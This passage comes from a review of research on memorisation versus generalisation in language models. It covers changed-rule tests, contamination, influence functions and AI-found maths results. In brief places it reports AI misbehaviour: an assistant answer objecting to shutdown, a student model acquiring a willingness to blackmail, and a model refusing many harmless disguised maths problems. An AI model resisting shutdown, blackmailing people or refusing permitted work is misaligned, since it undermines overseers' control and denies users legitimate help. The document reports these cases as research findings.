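To find out how much a model can store, they trained small transformers on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, which made 704 bits for each 64-token sequence. As the training set grew, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and only 3.83 with 32-bit parameters. Song and Ye adapted this method to get their much lower figure of 0.785,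 so capacity per parameter varies between transformers.

On real text, held-out loss rose as the training set approached the model's capacity. Once the training set exceeded that capacity, held-out loss fell and the model stored less about individual passages. This may be because a model without room to store each passage separately has to use what passages have in common. Morris and colleagues say that "grokking" begins at this point, but they compared separate models trained on different amounts of text, so their result does not show delayed generalisation within one run. Song and Ye's smaller networks also showed that models can generalise without exceeding their capacity.

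A model's limited capacity does not rule out recall on a particular test. If a model with 8 billion parameters can store 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is 0.002 bits per token, so the model cannot have stored most of its training text. But 1,000 test questions at 500 bits each would take up only about 0.002% of its capacity.

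### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Researchers often have no access to a model's training data and can only test its behaviour. One approach is to change the rules of a familiar task so that a memorised answer, or a routine that works only under the usual rules, gives the wrong result. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks. One was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83. Others included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

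A model could fail because it has not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added easy comprehension checks, such as asking which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse under the changed rules, as did GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. In arithmetic, some scores dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most tasks the models still did better than chance, so some of their ability carried over.

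The changed tasks may also be harder. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Their results suggest that difficulty is not the main cause. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 needs six extra symbols, so it should have been among the worst if difficulty explained the drop. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but left a substantial one in bases 9, 11 and 16.

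Models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recall can coexist. Newer models have long overtaken these four, so the size of the gap is now of historical interest.

### Maths problems with new names and numbers

A milder change keeps the method for solving a problem and alters its details. For GSM-Symbolic, published in 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school maths problems from the public test GSM8K and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, which they took as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

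Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. Much of the uncertainty comes from the small number of original problems. A model that gets 80 of 100 right has a standard error of four percentage points on that score alone, and the 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent tests. A test this small could easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the other 12 models may also be affected.

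The new versions also contained larger numbers. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Larger numbers can lower a model's score even if it has memorised nothing. If a problem takes four calculations and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it solves 92% of problems. If larger numbers reduce that to 95% per calculation, it solves 81%, a drop of 11 points.

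They then varied the format of the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2's performance no longer dropped when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to the computer, so its difficulty was probably with arithmetic. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation they found for the drop was patterns learned in training, though they acknowledge that some models may be very sensitive to the format of the prompt. They tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

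Newer models' results also depend on how the problems are changed. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) altered maths problems in Bangla and tested models including Llama-4-Scout and GPT-OSS-120B. The best models scored above 85% when only the numbers changed. Most scored below 80% when the change added another operation, but those problems take more work to solve, so the lower scores are poor evidence of recall.

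In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised the text of competition problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways, for example by reversing every word or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. They left the mathematics unchanged, and the prompt explained how to decode the text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the disguises well, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the disguised problems. Among the open models, average accuracy fell by up to 54%.

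The strong models evidently did not need the familiar wording, but they could still have recalled the answers. The problems had been public for a year or more and their answers had not changed, so a model could have decoded a problem and recognised it. The weak models' failures are equally ambiguous, because those models may have been unable to decode the text.

Even typing errors can lower scores. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added keyboard slips to 100 questions from each of several tests. GPT-5.4's accuracy in its standard mode fell from 95% to 79% on everyday physical reasoning and from 88% to 77% on yes/no reading questions. A drop does not necessarily mean that the model had memorised the clean version, because typing errors, unlike Golikov and colleagues' fully reversible disguises, can destroy information in the question.

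A model's wrong answers can help show whether it failed because it relied on recall or because the problem was too difficult. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) takes problems that a model can solve without writing out any reasoning and makes two versions of each. One changes a single number, which changes the answer, and the other only rewords the problem. A model that relies on recall may give the old answer to the first version, while one that cannot reliably do the new calculation should make other mistakes. The reworded version shows whether changing the text is enough to cause an error even when the answer stays the same.

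*ReverseMath* (2026) reverses a problem so that its original answer becomes part of the question. "Four pens at £3 each cost how much?" becomes "Four pens cost £12; how much is one?" A model that repeats the memorised answer, 12, is now wrong. Failure is harder to interpret, because the reversed problem may need a different method.

### Test questions that are in the training data in other words

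Contamination means that test questions, or close equivalents, are in the training data. Developers usually check for it by searching for matching strings, which misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They searched Olmo 3's public training data, covering 1% of the pretraining text and everything from the later stages. They used a language model to judge whether the closest matches were equivalent.

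Researchers found at least one equivalent for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Standard filters removed few of these equivalents. All the methods the researchers tried together caught 11% of the equivalents for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. They also found exact copies of about half the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

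It is debatable whether all of this should count as contamination. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training example is ordinary code that does so. A person who learned programming from such code would not be cheating on the exercise.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a test, exact in some runs and rewritten in others, and then tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see how far any improvement spread. MuSR is a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories.

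| Test | Fine-tuning data | Copied half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Rewritten copies | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Rewritten copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

If a model only recalls particular questions, its score should improve only on the copied half of the benchmark. This is roughly what happened with exact copies of MBPP. On MuSR, scores on both halves rose by more than 20 points, so the model had learned something about MuSR puzzles in general. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the improvement did not extend to the related benchmark. That comparison is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark throughout and might have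 been unable to show an improvement. Rewritten copies of MBPP did raise scores on its related benchmark, so their effect was not shallow.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed rewritten copies of 125 MuSR questions into ordinary fine-tuning data. They included four copies of each question per 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated for MBPP. All three models tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than they did after training without the copies. The rate is realistic for a single question, but with 125 questions copied, MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the training examples. A real training set may contain a much smaller share of any one kind of puzzle.

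A model cannot have seen questions written after its training data was collected, so Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continually refreshed tests. A new question can still closely match older ones, as when a programming problem calls for a well-known algorithm. New questions may also be harder than the old ones. If a model scores 90% on old questions and 80% on new ones, it helps to test another model whose training data predates both sets. If that model's score also falls by ten points, the new questions are probably just harder. Problems that nobody has solved are a stricter test, because there is no answer to recall.

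### Analogy to stored words

Besides recalling examples or applying a rule, a model could handle a new case by comparing it with similar examples it has stored. *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented adjectives. English turns some adjectives into nouns with "-ity" ("available", "availability") and others with "-ness" ("selfish", "selfishness"). The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings and measured which noun was more probable under GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns appeared in its training text. Muckatira and colleagues had sorted grammar items by exposure for a similar reason.

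They then fitted two kinds of simple model to the real adjectives in that text. One learns rules, such as "add -ity after -tive". The other compares a new word with stored words and gives similar ones more weight. The table shows how often the best version of each agreed with GPT-J:

| Ending | Example | Rule model | Analogy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% |
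| -ive | cormasive | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 70.3% |

The rule and analogy models make the same predictions for the regular endings, "-able" and "-ish", so the test cannot separate them there. The analogy model did better on the two irregular endings, though for "-ive" the difference from the best rule model was not statistically significant. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule model chose "-ity", while the analogy model that counted every occurrence chose "-ness", as did GPT-J. "Pepulative" resembles "manipulative", and the training text contained "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times.

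Hofmann and colleagues argue that GPT-J does not use rules even for regular endings. It was more confident about nouns that appeared over 100 times in its training data than about those that appeared at most ten times, whereas a pure rule would treat them alike. This is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual words, but it could also have a rule for new ones, just as Doshi and colleagues' networks both memorised false sums and learned a general method for addition. The case for analogy is therefore strongest for "-ous" and less certain for regular endings.

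GPT-J also differed from people. The choices of 22 English speakers were closest to those of an analogy model that counted each word once, however common it was, whereas GPT-J's were closest to those of a model that counted every occurrence. On the two irregular endings, GPT-4 agreed with people even less often than GPT-J did.

### Which test rules out which kind of memorisation

Each test rules out a different kind of memorisation. Ruling out lucky guesses requires a separate check, such as Treutlein and colleagues' baseline with shuffled names.

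| Result | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot continue a training passage | Word-for-word recall from that prompt | Recall from another prompt, or in other words |
| It does equally well without the passage in training | Dependence on that one copy | Dependence on near-copies |
| It has stored no extra bits about the passage | Stored detail beyond what the reference model predicts | Detail that the reference model has also stored |
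| It solves a reworded problem | Dependence on the exact wording | Recall of the answer |
| It solves a problem whose numbers and answer have changed | Recall of the old answer | A memorised method for that type of problem |
| It succeeds under changed rules | A routine that works only under the usual rules | Practice with the changed rules |
| It answers questions written after its training data was collected | Recall of those questions | Recall of older equivalents |
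| It handles invented words absent from its training text | Recall of those words | Analogy to similar words |

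## Tracing a behaviour back to the training data

Tests for recall can help show that a model worked something out, but they don't identify the training text that made this possible. To find that text, researchers can search the training data for passages that match an answer, use the model's parameters to estimate how much each passage contributed, or alter the data and train again. Only retraining directly tests whether a passage mattered, but for large models it is usually too expensive to do more than a few times.

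### Searching for matching passages

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's answer and its full training data. For one model, that data is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length (458 tokens).

The search is fast because the researchers built an index in advance that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the last three entries are "sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". To look up "the cat ran", the tool finds where that phrase would go in the list, just before "the cat sat on the mat", and compares it with the entries on either side. The longest match is "the cat". The tool finds the right place by repeatedly halving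 the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries, and it can search from every token of the answer at once.

The tool keeps the matches that are longest and made of the rarest words, then ranks the documents containing them by similarity to the whole conversation. In one example, an OLMo model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. One step, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in its fine-tuning data. The model could have copied that step or worked it out. Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the answer.

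Failing to find a match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, leaving short fragments that many documents share, so for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. The same problem affects inductive leaps, because the passages a model generalised from may share few words with its answer.

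### Estimating the influence of one passage

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example were given more or less weight. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over N passages. Suppose we add ε times the loss on one passage, z. Setting ε to 1/N is like adding a second copy of z to the training data. The best parameters then shift slightly, and so does any output f that depends on them. The influence of z is the rate at which f changes as ε increases from zero:

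influence of z on f = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

It is easiest to read this from the right:

- ∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on passage z with respect to each parameter. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters downhill.
- H, the Hessian, records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the shift in sharply curved directions, where moving would spoil the model's other predictions, and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat.
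- ∇f is the slope of the output, usually the log-probability of an answer. Multiplying it by the shift gives the total effect on the answer.

We can check the estimate on a model with a single parameter w. The loss on an example z is (w − z)²/2, so the best w is the average of the examples. Suppose four examples average 5, and we add a fifth, 10. The slope of the loss on the new example is 5 − 10 = −5, and H is 1. If f is w, the influence is 5, and with ε = 1/4 the predicted shift is 1.25. The true shift is 1, because the average rises to 6. If we started with 1,000 examples averaging 5 instead of four, the predicted shift would be 0.005 and the true one 0.004995. The estimate is accurate when adding the example changes w only slightly, and gets worse as the change grows.

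Language models need further approximations. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For the largest model, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They replaced H with a simpler matrix that treats the layers as independent, and they left out the parameters of the attention heads.

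The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters, which is not true of large networks. In practice, the method estimates how the finished model would respond to a little extra training on z, with a penalty for changing its parameters or its other predictions. This can differ from the result of retraining from scratch, which several earlier studies had found that influence functions predicted poorly.

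### Larger models and more abstract sources

Grosse and colleagues compared four models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, by searching at least 10 million training passages for those that most influenced a given answer. For the smallest model, these often shared only a few words with the question or answer. For the largest, they tended to share its subject or method. The table gives examples that the researchers picked from near the top of the rankings:

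| Answer | Passage for the smallest model | Passage for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant objects to being shut down | A political article containing "continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a computer, Hal, doesn't want its crew to leave |
| A solution to a word problem about selling clips | A legal dispute about clips on a lift | An explanation of averages that counts people's friends |
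| Search code with variables named A, B, C and D | Text that repeats A, B and C | The same search method written in Java |

Model size also affected transfer between languages. The researchers took the English passages that most influenced two English answers and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of those answers. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size.

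No single passage had much effect. The friends passage had an influence of 0.081 on the clips answer, so one extra copy would make the whole answer about 8% more probable. For famous quotations, the most influential passages all contained the quotation itself. This shows that the method can detect obvious recall, so its failure to find copied sentences behind ordinary answers is some evidence that the model did not copy those answers.

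The comparison between sizes is limited, however, because a larger, fine-tuned assistant had written many of the answers, including the first two in the table. The smallest model might have been unable to solve the clips problem, in which case its influential passages are little evidence of how it generalises. For a simple sentence about how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the relevant fact.

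Word order also mattered. The researchers invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured the influence of different ways of stating it. Sentences that gave the office before the name strongly influenced the model's ability to complete the name. When the name came first, the influence was much weaker, and deleting the office from the sentence made no difference. This fits the reversal curse, although influence functions could miss a link between the two directions that forms over a longer period of training.

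### Documents with the answer and documents with the method

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare factual recall with simple mathematics in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations.

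For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to slope questions with different numbers, but most factual questions had no such overlap. The top 100 documents included a method for calculating a slope, in code or equations, for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied procedures learned from such documents rather than retrieving answers.

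The absence of answers from the top 500 documents is stronger evidence for procedures in arithmetic than in the other tasks. A fact such as the height of Everest appears in many documents, but a particular calculation may appear in very few, so its answer could be missing from the top 500 because it is rare in the whole sample. The researchers searched part of the sample and found solution steps outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the models could have relied on those documents but apparently did not. For slopes and linear equations, the same search found only three steps, so the answers may have been missing mainly because they were rare. The case for procedures in the slope task therefore depends more on the methods found in highly ranked documents.

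Ruis and colleagues expected the most influential documents to hold a smaller share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts, as they should if a model generalises from many documents. In the larger model, these documents held a larger share for mathematics, though the researchers say this could be noise. They also acknowledge that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens might have missed rare documents that the models relied on heavily.

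### Whether influence scores find the right examples

These findings depend on the accuracy of the influence scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to errors in approximating H⁻¹ and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

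To check their method, Ruis and colleagues removed the documents it scored as most influential from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. The scores had therefore identified documents that mattered for fine-tuning, but the check did not cover pretraining, which was the subject of the main study.

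Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that studies of pretraining had assumed that influence functions work. They tested whether examples with high influence scores had properties relevant to the model's output. On average they did, but the type and share of relevant examples varied with the phenomenon, the model size and the method. This supports using the scores to look for broad patterns, but makes comparisons between model sizes less certain, because the method may work better at some sizes than at others.

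Experiments that add training data provide a different kind of evidence about procedures. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that training first on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, and that the type of sequence determined which skills improved. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that a similar initial stage improved later training on language, code and mathematics. Evidently, models can apply something useful from abstract procedures to other material. But these sequences contain no explanations of how to calculate a slope, so the experiments do not confirm where the Command R models learned to do it.

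### An animal preference from random numbers

The influential examples discussed so far have had some visible connection with the answer. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) showed that no such connection is necessary. Long and Paulo fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to continue lists of numbers, using continuations drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 999. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a teacher model with some trait generates the numbers.

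They first trained a model on all the numbers. For each number, they then estimated whether training on it would make that model more likely to name a chosen animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. The estimate compares two slopes, one for predicting the number and one for naming the chosen animal rather than 16 others. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists but masked some of the numbers, so that the model still read them but did not learn to predict them.

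Before training, the model named the elephant 17% of the time. Masking the 27% of numbers that most disfavoured elephants raised the rate to 80%, and masking half the numbers raised it to 92%. When Long and Paulo masked numbers at random, the rate stayed between 18% and 21%. Masking the numbers that most favoured elephants reduced it to almost zero. The same procedure raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but hardly changed it for polar bears.

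The effect came from many numbers rather than a few special ones. The researchers divided the ranking into tenths and masked one tenth at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they masked the most favourable tenth to 50% when they masked the least favourable. Each number seems to have a small influence, and masking many that act in one direction lets the others outweigh those that remain.

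The effective numbers differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different seeds or data orders. The effect of a training example therefore depends on the model as well as on the example's content. Suppose that training on the number 704 shifts two parameters by 0.2 and 0.1. In a model where the log-probability of "elephant" has slopes of 1 and 1 with respect to these parameters, it rises by 0.3. In another model, where the slopes are −1 and 1, the same shift lowers it by 0.1. Reading the training data alone would not reveal which of these would happen.

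Scores can become outdated even within a single model as it trains. When Long and Paulo calculated them on the original model instead of the one trained on random numbers, masking the numbers that opposed elephants raised the rate only to about 25–28%. They call the work preliminary and do not know why the method works. Subliminal learning can depend heavily on LoRA, which they used, so it is unclear how far the result extends to ordinary training.

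### Removing the obvious sources

A filtering experiment tests whether a model needs the examples that most plainly demonstrate an ability in order to learn it. Researchers train one model without those examples and another with the same amount of text removed at random. If only the filtered model lacks the ability, the examples were necessary. If the filtered model still has the ability, it can be learned from other data. This second result does not show what a model trained on the full data used, because a model might rely on obvious examples when they are available and on indirect ones when they are not.

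In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda cite experiments by Conmy in which a student model trained on a teacher's answers picked up traits such as negative emotion, political censorship and a willingness to blackmail. The student could still acquire a behaviour after the researchers had removed the documents that obviously displayed it. Rosser and colleagues conclude that tracing a behaviour is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the data.

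A behaviour's survival after filtering is convincing only if the filter worked. The filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried missed most reworded test questions, which a model could still learn from. Long and Paulo's experiment raises a different problem, because a filter based on meaning would have nothing to remove from its numbers.

A behaviour sometimes depends on training examples that are easy to overlook. In Qin and colleagues' question-formation task, changing the copying examples changed which rule the models learned, so a researcher looking only for example questions would have missed the data responsible. Using small transformers made the test practical, since the researchers could train 50 of them on each version of the data.

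### Why leaps are hard to attribute

Influence functions describe small changes to one trained model, but a leap can involve a large reorganisation during training. Grosse and colleagues expected their method to miss both the formation of complex circuits and reorganisations like those in grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, for example, scores calculated after training would estimate how each training pair affects the rule the network has already learned, which may differ from how the pair helped to create it. Barez and colleagues also cover TracIn, which adds up estimates from several points in training. This covers more of the process, but each estimate still describes only a small step.

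Adding up scores also fails when an ability depends on a threshold. In the earlier illustration of circuit efficiency, a network favours the general rule when it has more than 1,000 training pairs and memorising when it has fewer. Suppose it has learned the rule from 4,000 pairs. Removing any one pair makes almost no difference, so each has an influence near zero, and the total for 3,500 pairs may also be small. Yet the network would lose the rule if it were trained further on only the remaining 500. Adding up scores suited the elephant experiment much better, because many small effects combined to change one answer gradually.

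Finally, attribution cannot explain why a model preferred one rule over others that also fitted its examples, a problem known as underdetermination. In the table of yes/no rules, all eight rules fitted the same five labels, so even a perfect attribution score for each label would not explain the choice between them. In the question-formation task, some networks trained on the same mix of examples learned the right rule and others learned the wrong one. These runs differed only in their seeds, so the examples alone cannot account for the difference.

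## Problems with no known answer

A model that solves a problem nobody has solved before cannot be recalling the answer, because no training document contains it. This holds even if the training data is secret.

A correct solution does not show how the model found it. The model may have combined published methods in a way experts would have managed with more time, or it may have tried a huge number of approaches. A person may have supplied the decisive hint, or the problem may already have been solved in an old paper that few people remember.

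### Erdős problems that already had answers

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. Epoch AI counts 1,217 of them, 652 still unsolved. As The Decoder explains, "open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them.

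Finding those papers was a useful literature search, not an inductive leap. Obscure problems are the most likely to have a forgotten solution, and some may be easy. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had wondered whether modern techniques could resolve many of them. A famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades is much less likely to have an overlooked solution.

### The unit distance conjecture

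Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a more common distance becomes 1. Two grid points are √m apart when their horizontal and vertical gaps, a and b, satisfy a² + b² = m, so the best m is one with many such sums:

| m | Sums of two squares | Grid points at distance √m from a given point | Pairs, ignoring edges |
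|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0² + 1² | 4 | 2n |
| 5 | 1² + 2² | 8 | 4n |
| 65 | 1² + 8², 4² + 7² | 16 | 8n |
| 1,105 | 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31², 23² + 24² | 32 | 16n |

Larger grids allow better choices of m, and the number of pairs grows as n^(1 + C/log log n) for a constant C. The extra exponent, C/log log n, shrinks as n grows. With C = 1, it is 0.38 for a million points and 0.18 for 10¹⁰⁰. Erdős conjectured that the extra exponent must shrink towards zero for every arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this, using arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

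Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, describe what was already known. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists study many larger systems of this kind, called number fields, each with a size called its degree. The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to choose one other field and let the points spread further out. Sawin explains that this only gives Erdős's bound again, so it gives no sign that changing the field could help.

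The model instead limited how far the points could spread and used a sequence of fields of increasing degree. Mathematicians already knew how to build such sequences and had used them for error-correcting codes and sphere packing. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of limited degree, but found the idea of increasing the degree daunting. The model's contribution was to apply the sequences to this problem and find settings that worked.

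The nine mathematicians who wrote the commentary differ on this among themselves. Arul Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one, but they had no particular reason to look. Both can be right, because seeing that a neglected approach deserves effort is part of solving a problem.

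Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. A solver without k bits of hints can try all 2ᵏ possibilities, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and a trillion for 40. The hint "look for a counterexample" takes one bit, though it was worth more here because most experts believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the full set of hints is fairly short. If he is right, patient search could replace much of the insight. The model's written reasoning fits this. Shankar reports that the model ran quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

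Human guidance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the mathematics in one attempt before people helped improve the write-up. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system of many agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, later found the same central construction after 15 rounds. That suggests other models could have found the idea too, provided Gemini's training data ended before the announcement. However, the researchers knew by then that the conjecture was false, and even telling a system to look for a counterexample would be a valuable hint.

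### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of n complex numbers into another such list. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two sufficiently close points to the same place. According to the conjecture, such a map never sends any two points to the same place, so it can be undone. For instance, (x, y) → (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes it.

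The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is always −2, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

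The map is quick to check but hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao notes that the determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must cancel. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map.

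The map does have a simple idea behind it, which mathematicians worked out afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic gives a cubic, and three different pairs can give the same cubic:

(t − 1)(t² − 5t + 6) = (t − 2)(t² − 4t + 3) = (t − 3)(t² − 3t + 2)

A small change to one pair cannot turn it into another with the same product, because the root of the linear factor would have to jump. Once the linear and quadratic factors are scaled in a fixed way, multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally. The hard part is restricting the pairs to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one restriction works, but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why it does.

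The ingredients are therefore elementary, and the new part is an explicit map that nobody had found, so Claude could not have recalled it. When Cook asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery, Claude said it was still open (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). The human contribution is less clear than for the unit distance result. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map.

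### The Unique Games Conjecture

Gowers wrote in May that a proof of the unit distance conjecture would have been more disturbing than a disproof, because a proof seemed to need a major new idea. In October, OpenAI released a proof of another famous conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002.

The Unique Games Conjecture is about systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that wraps round at a prime p. If some choice of values satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because setting one variable fixes the variables connected to it. The conjecture is that when the best choice satisfies only 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard for a large enough p, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution.

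A proof has to turn a problem already known to be hard into a system of such equations. To do this, researchers encode a possible solution as a much longer string, so that comparing a few entries can expose errors. For a three-bit message, the Hadamard code has eight entries, each recording whether the number of ones in some subset of the bits is odd or even. The long code has 256 entries, one for every yes/no rule with three inputs. Earlier attempts to prove the conjecture used these two codes and did not succeed.

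Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, was one of the first to study the new proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first reaction, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". After studying it for several weeks with Khot and others, she described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test" (Aaronson, 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*). The new code has a tree structure and avoids the limits of both older codes. So the proof's overall plan is recognisable and its code is related to a familiar one, but the part that had blocked earlier attempts is new. The proof checker Lean has verified the result.

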